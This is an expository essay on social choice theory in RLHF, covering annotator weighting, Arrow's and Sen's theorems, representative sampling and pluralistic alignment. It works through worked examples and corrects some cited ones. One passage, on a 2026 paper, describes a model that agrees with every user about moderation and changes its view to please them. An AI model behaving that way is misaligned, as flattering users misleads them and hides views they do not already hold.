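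Weighting annotators unequally can give more accurate answers to factual questions. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among the three is right 79% of the time, less often than the expert alone. The most accurate rule weights each person by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the person is right. This gives the expert a weight of about 2.2 and the others about 0.4 each, so the expert always decides.

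That argument does not apply to questions of value, where there may be no agreed correct answer against which to measure expertise. But there are other reasons to weight annotators unequally. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to a minority when a text particularly affects it. A developer might also need unequal weights to correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 5% of the annotators, each of its members must count nearly five times as much as an annotator outside the group for the group to have proportional influence.

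### How elections and RLHF differ

In work done at the same time, Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, examined how far the comparison with voting holds. In their account annotators correspond to voters, their comparisons to ballots, and a prompt together with a response to a candidate. The reward model corresponds to the voting rule, because it turns people's preferences into a collective assessment. They found differences at each stage:

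| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list of candidates | A few samples from an infinite space of prompts and responses |
| Participants | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every candidate | A sample of annotators, each of whom compares a few responses |
| Result | One winner or a short list | A score for any response, including new ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the benefit that voters get from the outcome | Performance across all possible prompts and responses |

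*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning voting rules from data, credits Dai and Fleisig with the further point that the model changes as developers collect feedback. This is like an election in which the candidates change during the voting.

Dai and Fleisig conclude that a developer faces two separate problems, combining conflicting preferences and extending the result to responses nobody has judged. They say that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on extending the result. Voting theorists had mostly studied how to combine preferences, assuming that all the options were already on the ballot.

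To treat both problems together, they describe each prompt and response by a list of numerical features, a, and each person by a list of weights, θ, for how much each feature matters to that person. The person's reward for the response is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. A voting rule for RLHF is then a function f that assigns a score to every possible a, and it must work for people and responses outside the training data.

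Some axioms carry over with a change in wording. The reworded unanimity axiom requires that whenever everyone in the population prefers a to a′ by more than some margin ε, f scores a more than ε above a′, even if no annotator ever saw either response. Other axioms, such as a ban on ties, have no clear equivalent because the aim is no longer to choose one winner.

Their version of the Condorcet condition is more questionable. It requires f to favour a over a′ when the average reward difference across the population favours a by more than ε. Dai and Fleisig say that the average captures the idea of majority preference, but the option with the higher average reward is not always the one most people prefer. In the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, 60% prefer A but B has the higher average value, so Dai and Fleisig's condition would require B to score higher even though Condorcet's would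 favour A.

Dai and Fleisig also suggest evaluating rules by distortion, which measures how much average benefit a rule can lose, in the worst case, because it has limited information about people's preferences. For example, an annotator may like both long answers and answers without gender stereotypes but care much more about avoiding stereotypes, and comparisons may not reveal this. Dai and Fleisig propose looking for a reward function that does reasonably well under all the preferences that could have produced the observed comparisons, whereas standard RLHF looks for the one that best explains those comparisons.

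The two papers disagree about priorities. Conitzer and colleagues emphasize clones and annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the result. Dai and Fleisig think strategic feedback is less pressing when there are very many options and the outcome is a set of scores. They put more emphasis on distortion and say that the right axioms depend on the decision. Halpern and colleagues later added that a good reward model is not enough, because people interact with the trained language model, which may lack its reward model's properties.

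### Attempts to build and test the designs

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) use worked examples to show that the choice of rule matters, then propose designs. Dai and Fleisig (2024) offer definitions and a research programme. Neither paper reports an experiment, but researchers have since tested several parts of these proposals.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested choosing annotators the way members of a citizens' assembly are chosen. They used comparisons from 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset that records annotators' demographic details, and drew a panel of 145 of them that roughly matched the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on the panel's comparisons alone and another on everyone's comparisons, weighting each person by their chance of being on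 such a panel.

The test questions came from 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier project. The language model GPT-5.2 judged which answers fitted the principles best. For the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, the panel-trained model's answers beat those of a model trained on the full pool 61.8% of the time. The weighted version won only 52.0% of the time.

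These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels they might have drawn. If a representative mix of people were the main cause of the improvement, the two methods should have produced more similar results. The researchers trained on only one panel, so chance may have affected the results. Both methods also gave each annotator's comparisons a fixed total weight, while training on the full pool gave more influence to people who supplied more comparisons. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were recorded as being in the United States.

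The version of RLCHF that combines rankings already exists in crude form. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting a reward model. In effect, this applies Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. But the engineers treat minority votes as noise, so they have not chosen the rule to settle disagreements. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that, with an almost unlimited annotation budget, a method combining Borda and Copeland scores gave more stable reward estimates than comparing random pairs. This result concerns efficiency and provides little evidence about fairness.

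The approach in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) is close to the version that combines ratings. It uses a separate reward model for each annotator and rules for combining the rewards.

Freedman, one of the position paper's 12 authors, has since built a small version of the vote at answer time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives each annotator a personal reward model made from a few shared components, so adding a person requires estimating only a few numbers. A jury of these reward models ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks one. As people's values change, the developer recruits new annotators and drops the oldest reward models from the jury.

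Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with different weights on six moral values such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose one answer under plurality voting and instant runoff, and another under the Borda count and Copeland's rule.

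The choice of rule therefore seems to matter most when jurors disagree. The experiment is weak evidence about real people, because Freedman set the moral weights by hand and generated the jurors' preferences with the same kind of formula that the reward models use. Freedman acknowledges that the experiment is too small to support general conclusions.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and several universities, studies the version that selects several answers. Its method starts with a large pool of simulated individuals and chooses a few whose views represent the pool on a given question. If the system consults ten of them, a like-minded 10% of the pool should have at least one representative, and a like-minded 20% should have two. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a random sample on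 the order of 10,000 people can approximately represent a population of billions.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the selection method on 310 participants in an online discussion of the 2024 campus protests in the United States, and on users of a Reddit forum for personal advice. A language model simulated each person from information such as their earlier statements. A cheaper model predicted what each simulated person would say, so the system had to generate answers from only three to ten of them. The chosen groups met the proportionality condition more often than groups chosen at random or by a standard clustering method. Performance fell as the number of representatives rose, probably because the system then had to represent smaller groups. The researchers left combining the chosen answers into one response for future work.

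They measured representation of the simulated people, not the real ones, because they had no access to the real people's preferences about the responses. In the theory, the guarantee weakens as the simulations become less faithful. Other researchers are working on that problem. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method that predicts which of two responses a particular annotator would prefer, or whether they would be neutral. It relies on examples of that person's earlier judgments, including their reasons and data on how they used the annotation interface.

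## The argument from Arrow's and Sen's theorems

Six weeks before the Berkeley workshop, Mishra (2023) used voting theory in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* to reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Conitzer and colleagues later did. Critics of RLHF had complained that annotators do not resemble users. Mishra assumed for the sake of argument that they do, and asked whether they could then train a model democratically. Using impossibility theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, Mishra argued that no democratic procedure can align one model with everyone.

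### Annotators as Arrow's voters

In Mishra's version of RLHF, the options are sequences of prompts and responses. Each annotator has a personal reward function and therefore ranks the options consistently. An aggregation rule combines these rankings into a collective preference. The reward model would have to learn this collective preference, though Mishra does not describe how engineers fit such a model.

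Mishra then requires the rule to meet Arrow's conditions, one of which is that there is no dictator. With three or more options, any rule that meets all the other conditions must give one annotator all the power. Mishra adds that having no dictator is a weak requirement, since a process controlled by two annotators would meet it and still be undemocratic.

Arrow's theorem applies to a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, even though majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two options. The model puts every response on a single scale, but separate majority votes on many pairs can form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. Asking only for the best response doesn't avoid the problem, because a similar theorem, which Conitzer and colleagues mention, covers rules that pick a winner instead of a ranking.

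Mishra's conclusion that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every annotator equally is less secure than the premises. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat annotators equally, so Arrow's theorem does not make equal treatment hard to achieve. Developers can choose from many such rules, but the rules can give different results, and each lacks at least one of Arrow's other properties.

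Mishra's illustration does not show this well. In it, 30% of annotators rank three options 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra reports that option 1 wins under plurality voting and option 2 under majority voting. But option 2 has the most first places, so it wins under plurality, and no option beats both others by majority, since 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. The earlier example with 23 voters, in which three rules produce three different winners, supports Mishra's point better.

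### Sen's theorem on individual rights

Sen's theorem, from 1970, concerns choices that ought to belong to one person. If you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls to be white. Sen considered rules that choose from a set of options and asked for three properties:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
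- It never chooses an option if everyone prefers some other available option.
- At least two people each have a pair of options over which they alone decide. If such a person prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y.

No rule satisfies all three conditions. In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

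Suppose each man gets to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude would rather nobody read it, which rules out "Prude reads". Lewd would rather read it himself, which rules out "nobody reads". That leaves "Lewd reads", but both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the rule must reject "Lewd reads" too.

Mishra adapts the example to three statements that a model might make about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), or its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. These rankings do not produce the inconsistency that Mishra finds. Both annotators prefer 3 to 1. If B decides between 2 and 3, then 2 wins, and there is no statement that both annotators prefer to it. An inconsistency would require B to rank the statements 1, 2, 3, which makes little sense for someone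 who wants to defend the party.

The faulty example does not affect Sen's theorem, but applying the theorem to a shared model is also problematic. Sen's rights cover options that differ only in one person's private affairs. If a company's model describes a party the same way to everyone, that description is not any one person's private affair, and it is unclear why any one annotator should decide it.

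The idea fits better when a system can answer each user differently. Mishra also mentions a user in a classroom who does not want to see language they consider racist. A developer could respect that wish without changing what anyone else sees. Sen's conflict could then arise only if users cared about the answers others receive, as Prude and Lewd care about each other's reading. The developer could ignore such preferences, but would then sometimes override a preference that everyone shares. In Sen's story, Lewd would read the book even though both men would prefer that Prude read it.

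Mishra also infers that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows only that any given rule fails for at least one combination of preferences, which actual users may not have.

### Mishra's policy advice

Mishra recommends that developers state their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes how a model was built and what it is for. Two companies could hire annotators with identical preferences and still train different models because they combined the preferences differently. An auditor would need to know each company's rule to compare the models properly. Mishra thinks it would be simplest for users if all developers adopted the same rule, but sees no obvious way for them to agree on one.

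Reasonable rules produce different results from the same ballots, which is enough to support this advice without either theorem. In practice, a developer would have to disclose more than the name of a rule, because most have not knowingly chosen one. The survey by Halpern and colleagues also shows that the ranking depends on which responses the engineers sampled and whether they took majority votes before fitting the reward model.

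Mishra also advises developers to build a family of models for particular groups and tasks instead of aiming for one universally aligned model. Arrow's theorem gives little support for this advice, because it applies to small groups too. Even three people ranking three responses can produce a cycle. Narrower models help to the extent that the members of each group disagree less, which would have to be measured.

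### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Conitzer and colleagues mention Mishra's paper only in a footnote and draw a different lesson from Arrow's theorem. They take it as a reason to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives and then compare the many rules that remain.

Ordinary RLHF already gives up Arrow's independence condition, which says that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. A fitted reward model roughly follows the Borda count, which satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. Suppose three people rank blue first, red second and green third, and two people rank red first, green second and blue third. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red beats blue by seven points to six. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a similar five-voter example to show that RLHF can reward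 an option that loses to another by majority vote.

Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives in RLHF means that the same annotators, with the same views, could produce a different ranking of two responses if the sample had contained a different third one. That third response may be in the sample only because the model happened to generate it when engineers collected the data, whereas a candidate in an election has at least decided to run. Some dependence of this kind may be acceptable, since people's rankings of other options can carry information about the two in question, but it is hard to defend when the sample is arbitrary.

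Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. A developer who uses ratings instead can order responses by their average rating. This method follows unanimous preferences, never forms a cycle, has no dictator, and compares two responses without considering any third.

Averaging ratings works only if everyone uses the rating scale in the same way. Suppose one annotator rates two responses 9 and 6, and another rates them 2 and 4. The first response wins by an average of 5.5 to 5. If the second annotator had expressed the same opinions with a wider spread, as 4 and 8, the second response would have won by 7 to 6.5. Averaging also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, as the earlier example of maximum error rates showed.

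Maximising total welfare need not be computationally difficult. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that it is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve routinely, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Obtaining comparable utilities is harder. A standard reward model does not provide them, even though its scores are numbers, because engineers derive the scores from how often responses win comparisons.

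Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every combination of rankings, including combinations that may never occur. If responses differ only in how blunt they are, and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from their ideal degree of bluntness, nobody would rank the middle one of three responses last. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which together produce a majority cycle, could not all occur, because each response comes last in one of them. With an odd number of annotators, majority voting would then give a consistent ranking.

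Real responses differ in length, accuracy, politics and much else, so there is no general reason to expect people's preferences to lie along one scale. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. This cannot be true for every population and set of responses. If everyone's preferences do lie along one scale, cycles do not appear however many people vote. With three responses and all rankings equally likely, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%. A cycle among poor responses also matters little if one good response beats them all.

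The same paper cites a more favourable 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if only one annotator judges each comparison, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. But each majority is then a single person, so the result gives little reason to think that RLHF follows majorities in the population.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that always return the same ranking for the same ballots. A developer could instead draw one annotator at random and follow that person's ranking. This method respects unanimity and independence, never produces a cycle, and gives no individual lasting power. However, any one user gets the answer that a single annotator wanted.

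*Jackpot!* proposes a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. For the 23 ballots, it selects A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get opposing answers.

### Qiu's samples of people and issues

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters rank every option, but each annotator in RLHF judges only a tiny fraction of what a model might be asked. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) includes this limitation in its theory. It covers a large population and a large, possibly infinite, set of issues, some more important than others. The developer sees only a sample of pairs, each made up of a randomly drawn issue and one person's opinion on it. A procedure must use this sample to choose a complete set of positions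 on all issues from a limited collection, which for AI is the set of behaviours that a given language model could learn.

When every issue has two possible answers, Qiu measures a set of positions by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue. A set that agrees with 70% of the sample might agree with far fewer people in the population, because the procedure picked it for matching the sample. Qiu applies a standard bound from statistical learning theory to rule this out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two rates differ by no more than ε for every available set of positions, provided that the number of sampled opinions n satisfies

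n ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which the available sets of positions include every combination of answers. A more flexible model has a higher V and needs more data. Halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many opinions. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. With the required number of opinions, choosing the positions that match the most of them comes within 2ε of the best achievable agreement rate.

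This result supports sampling only if the people and issues are drawn at random from the population and from the questions that matter, whereas developers hire annotators and often select prompts by hand. The formula also gives no usable number for a modern language model, because c is unspecified and V would be enormous. High agreement does not mean fairness either. If the same 60% of people disagree with the other 40% on every issue, the best set of positions matches the 60%'s views every time.

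Arrow's independence condition does not apply to an issue with two answers, because there is no third answer that could affect the choice between them. Cycles can still cause problems when issues are linked. Suppose the 23 voters decide three equally important issues, A against B, B against C, and A against C, and the answers must form a consistent ranking. The ranking that matches the most opinions is then B, C, A, which overrules the 12 voters who prefer A to B.

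For issues with three or more possible outcomes, Qiu proves a counterpart to Arrow's theorem. If the procedure may output any ranking on any issue, it cannot meet all of these conditions with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows:

- It respects unanimous preferences.
- Its ranking of two outcomes does not depend on opinions about other outcomes.
- It settles on one order for two outcomes unless the population splits exactly evenly between them.

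Qiu does not need to exclude dictators separately, because the procedure takes anonymous opinions as input and so cannot favour anyone. The last condition rules out random outcomes as a way around the impossibility result.

The proof reduces Qiu's setting to Arrow's. It starts with an election with an odd number of voters and replaces each voter with an equal share of the population that holds that voter's views. No pair of outcomes can tie, so with unlimited data the procedure settles on a single ranking. The procedure would then be a fixed rule with all of Arrow's properties, which Arrow's theorem rules out.

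Another theorem covers models that cannot produce every ranking. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes privileged if the model can always switch to it from the reverse order without changing anything else. The impossibility also holds, under suitably adapted conditions, whenever privileged orders form a cycle of three or more outcomes. If there is no such cycle, at least one collection of rankings with that structure allows a procedure that meets all the conditions. It is not known whether every such collection does.

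Limits on what a model can output may avoid the impossibility results, much as limits on people's preferences do. Qiu suggests that tendencies from pretraining, such as treating similar cases alike, could create privileged orders, but does not measure them in any language model.

### What a developer can learn from an impossibility theorem

Dai and Fleisig warn against the naive conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable. A developer who knows the theorem can stop looking for a rule with every attractive property and should distrust anyone who offers one. The developer can also ask which of Arrow's conditions an existing pipeline breaks.

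A pipeline can violate more than one of Arrow's conditions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, note that the Borda count respects unanimous preferences but that linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, cannot reproduce it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts that even an optimally trained linear model can score a response above one that every annotator preferred to it. This failure comes from the limits of the model, and a developer who relied on Arrow's theorem alone would miss it.

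Arrow's theorem does not show how often conflicts arise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes classical guarantees as typically worst-case and suggests using the axioms as a vocabulary for auditing trained systems. An audit for Arrow's conditions could be simple. A developer could have the same annotators rank several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and count the majority cycles. The developer could then refit the reward model with one response left out and count how often two others swap places in its ranking.

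## Pluralistic alignment and its workshops

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues questioned whether developers should want one ranking of responses for everybody, the goal that Arrow's theorem restricts. They argued that AI systems should be able to represent many human values and perspectives, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. The 12 authors came from the University of Washington, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI. They published at the same 2024 conference as Conitzer and colleagues, but the two papers have no author in common.

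Like Casper and colleagues, Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF treats disagreement as noise. They want developers to treat it as information, because a general-purpose model serves people with different aims. They also consider accepting competing perspectives valuable in itself.

An earlier project by the same group, *Value Kaleidoscope*, started from conflicts between one person's values. Someone who considers lying to protect a friend's feelings may care about both honesty and friendship. A vote among many such people would produce a verdict without showing that each of them felt torn.

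### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose a population is asked whether a government may moderate what people post on social media. 50% say no, because moderation threatens liberty. Another 30% say yes, to prevent terrorism, and 15% say yes, to limit false information. The remaining 5% want officials to approve every post in advance.

An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer in its response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A developer may add restrictions, for example for safety. Here the model would explain the concerns about liberty, terrorism and false information, and would probably leave out advance approval.

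A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a particular value. For example, it would argue against moderation if asked for a libertarian view, but would probably defend some moderation if asked to put national security first. A model that training has tied so closely to one outlook that it cannot adopt others will be less useful to people who do not share that outlook.

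A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If asked the question 1,000 times, it would answer no about 500 times and recommend advance approval about 50 times. This helps researchers who want to simulate a population or test a survey, but a company would not want its customer service to vary this way.

Overton pluralism can create false balance if the window includes poorly supported answers. A model steered towards a group can stereotype it, and a distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. One model may also be unable to meet all three definitions, because a long answer that covers every view does not reproduce how often people give each short answer.

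*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that no property of a model's overall output guarantees pluralism in a conversation. Suppose a model agrees with every user about moderation. Its answers across all users would match the population's views perfectly, yet no user would meet a view they did not already hold. The paper therefore examines whether a model can disagree when a user makes a contested claim, keep to its view under pressure, and, if it changes its mind, make clear whether it did so for a reason or to please the user.

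### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also proposed three kinds of benchmark, each with more than one quantity to maximise.

A multi-objective benchmark reports every score separately. Suppose model A scores 90 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, model B scores 70 and 85, and model C scores 65 and 80. B beats C on both measures, so C drops out. A and B both stay at the top of the leaderboard because neither beats the other on both. Choosing a single winner requires a weighting. Equal weights favour B by 77.5 to 75, while counting helpfulness double favours A by 80 to 75.

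A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can follow different weightings on request. Let F be a set of weightings and M_f the model when steered towards weighting f. One possible score is

Σ f(M_f), summed over every f in F.

Suppose F contains two weightings, one that counts only helpfulness and one that counts only harmlessness. A model that scores 70 on both measures however it is steered gets a total of 140. A model that scores 90 for helpfulness when steered toward helpfulness, and 85 for harmlessness when steered toward harmlessness, gets 175. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. They also point out that many philosophers think some values cannot be traded off, a possibility this kind of test rules out from the start.

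A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how much each member of a chosen group likes a response and combines these ratings with a welfare function. Conitzer and colleagues arrived at the same formula when they proposed combining predicted ratings into a reward. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of welfare functions with one adjustable number, α. For ratings j₁ to j_n,

w_α = ((1/n) · Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

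At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean takes its place. A higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. The earlier example of two responses and four people shows how much depends on α:

| Ratings | α = 0 (average) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (geometric mean) | α → ∞ (lowest rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7 | 6.25 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The winner changes between α = 0.5 and α = 1, and the ratings don't determine which value a developer should use. A developer could instead count the jurors who rate a response above some threshold. With a threshold of 5, the second response wins by four jurors to three. All these methods depend on comparable ratings.

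### How training narrowed the range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. A model trained to predict internet text learns to give answers roughly as often as they appear there, but alignment training does not teach it to match those frequencies. The earlier 60–40 example shows how RLHF can almost completely remove the response a minority prefers.

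They tested models from early 2024 or earlier on 741 questions from international opinion surveys. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each multiple-choice answer, averaged over five versions of the prompt. They compared these probabilities with people's survey answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They also measured entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The average entropy of the American survey answers was 0.99.

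| Model | Distance from US answers, before and after alignment | Entropy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, trained into Alpaca | 0.38, 0.41 | 1.38, 1.15 |
| LLaMA, trained into Tulu | 0.38, 0.52 | 1.38, 0.67 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.43, 0.56 | 1.20, 0.61 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.37, 0.53 | 1.19, 0.51 |
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | 0.36, 0.52 | 1.40, 0.81 |
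| GPT-3 | 0.40, 0.42 | 1.24, 0.76 |

Alignment moved every model further from the American, Japanese and German answers. Before alignment, the models' answers varied more than Americans' answers did, and afterwards all but Alpaca's varied less. On a 120-question personality test, Gemma's distance from human answers rose from 0.29 to 0.56. GPT-3 was the exception, as its distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two versions they tested were the same model before and after alignment.

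A further check makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers shuffled each model's probabilities among the possible answers, which kept their spread but removed any information about which answers people favour. For the larger Llama 2 model, shuffling raised the distance from Americans' answers from 0.37 to 0.51 in the unaligned version and from 0.53 to 0.67 in the aligned one, so both versions' original probabilities contained some information about which answers Americans prefer. But the unaligned version was still slightly closer to Americans' answers after shuffling than the aligned version was before it. The measure penalises concentrating probability on a few answers so heavily that a model can do fairly well even if its probabilities contain little information about public opinion.

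The experiment also does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Alpaca and Tulu are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on examples of instructions and answers, without reinforcement learning, and Tulu's answers still narrowed sharply.

Later findings are similar but more cautious. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, a project called Spectrum Tuning found that current training after the text-prediction stage "often reduces distributional pluralism".

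A model's answers can vary less and still show that people disagree. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to label answers as positive, negative or covering both sides. A model that always covers both sides has no variety by this measure, but each of its answers presents the disagreement. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the argument that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer conversational answers tend to include several perspectives. Multiple-choice tests cannot detect this range of perspectives within an answer.

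Researchers have also tried to train or steer models towards pluralism directly:

- *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives itself. An earlier system had combined the output of several community-specific models.
- *VISPA* (2026) selects values relevant to a question and adjusts a model's internal activations to produce a comment from each, without retraining. The paper reports improvements on all three kinds of pluralism, on healthcare and general questions.

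These results show that the three aims are at least partly achievable, but they do not show that widely used chatbots achieve them. A model that seems steerable may be following the wrong values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended policy, so checking only their decisions would have missed the difference.

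### Where the framework still needs an aggregation rule

Pluralism reduces how often a developer must choose one answer for everyone, but it doesn't remove the need to combine people's judgments.

Someone must decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support, which amounts to a vote with a quota. With a quota of 10%, the moderation example has three reasonable answers. If the researchers then split the 15% who worry about false information into 8% who worry about elections and 7% who worry about health, both groups fall below the quota and the concern disappears from the model's response, although nobody has changed their mind. The result also depends on the population surveyed, since advance approval would count as reasonable in a country where 12% support it.

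*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of properties that a system must not violate, and allows Overton and steerable pluralism only above it. The floor does not depend on opinion polls, but people may disagree about where it should be.

Distributional pluralism is an aggregation rule. Drawing an answer from a model that matches the population exactly is equivalent to following one person chosen at random, which the previous section described as a way around Arrow's theorem. Steerable pluralism avoids a vote when a user names a precise ethical theory. But if the user names a nationality or a religion, its members will disagree, and the developer must choose which of their views to present.

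The problem is most obvious when a system acts instead of writing an answer. An AI agent that moderates a website must either remove a post or leave it up. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system with several objectives must eventually choose one policy from those that no alternative beats on every objective. The system can use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which is impractical at scale.

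*Pluralistic Alignment over Time* (Klassen et al., 2024) suggests a less drastic option, in which a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. If 60% of a community want strict moderation and 40% want little, the system might follow the minority in four out of ten disputed cases, though someone would still have to decide which four. A majority vote on each case would never follow the minority.

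*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving options unranked where people disagree too much. The method keeps a comparison only if a required share of users supports it. Among the 23 voters from earlier, 52% prefer A to B, 57% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. If a comparison needs 60% support, only C over A is kept, which removes the cycle. The method accurately shows how much people agree, but in this example it leaves the choice between B and C open.

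Where a single policy is unavoidable, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, show how to choose it with voting rules. A system that makes a series of decisions has infinitely many possible policies, so people cannot rank them in a list. The researchers instead describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The set of all policies then forms a geometric shape, and volume within it measures a person's preferences. If someone prefers a policy to those that fill 90% of the shape, it is in that person's top tenth. The Borda count and approval voting can use these rankings, so different people's rewards need not be on the same scale.

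Other researchers prefer a variety of models to one shared model. Lu and Van Kleek (2024), in *Model Plurality*, argue for variety in data, architectures, fine-tuning and the wider market for models. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as letting stakeholders set their own targets, which removes the need for a unified one. This approach works for private tasks, but not when several people must accept the same decision.

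### Kasirzadeh's critique

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh accepts the aim of pluralism but thinks researchers have adopted it without enough thought. In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes first-order choices about what counts as a value and how to measure it from second-order choices about who has the legitimate authority to make those decisions, and by what process.

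In an October 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh listed more first-order choices: which population to ask, whether to use comparisons or written principles, and how to aggregate answers and resolve conflicts. She said that many projects were not based on theories of value pluralism and that some of their choices seemed rather random. A developer who makes such choices still relies on unstated assumptions about what is legitimate.

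Kasirzadeh warns that this can lead to "pluralistic value-washing", in which minor variety hides a single set of values. For example, a company might offer users 20 political personas but decide alone which ones to include and which topics they may discuss. The product would meet Sorensen and colleagues' definition of steerable, but the company would have made every important decision. The argument applies equally to voting, because choosing the Borda count to combine judgments doesn't settle who had the right to choose it.

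A related abstract, *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, calls recent pluralistic and collective efforts "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect". It proposes judging them on five dimensions: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy.

The complaint about theory has some support. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined highly cited alignment papers for their theory of value. The draft list of questions did not ask whether the papers engaged with human values, because the team at first assumed that papers about value alignment would. A satire, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), takes the worry about legitimacy to an extreme. Its fictional company promises that its machines will select a diverse and value-aligned range of people to mulch, and treats the machines as inevitable.

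Sorensen and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that they did not aim to settle whom or what developers should align models to, and that developers must justify their design decisions. Their definitions are still useful for checking whether a system does what its developer claims, whoever chose the goal.

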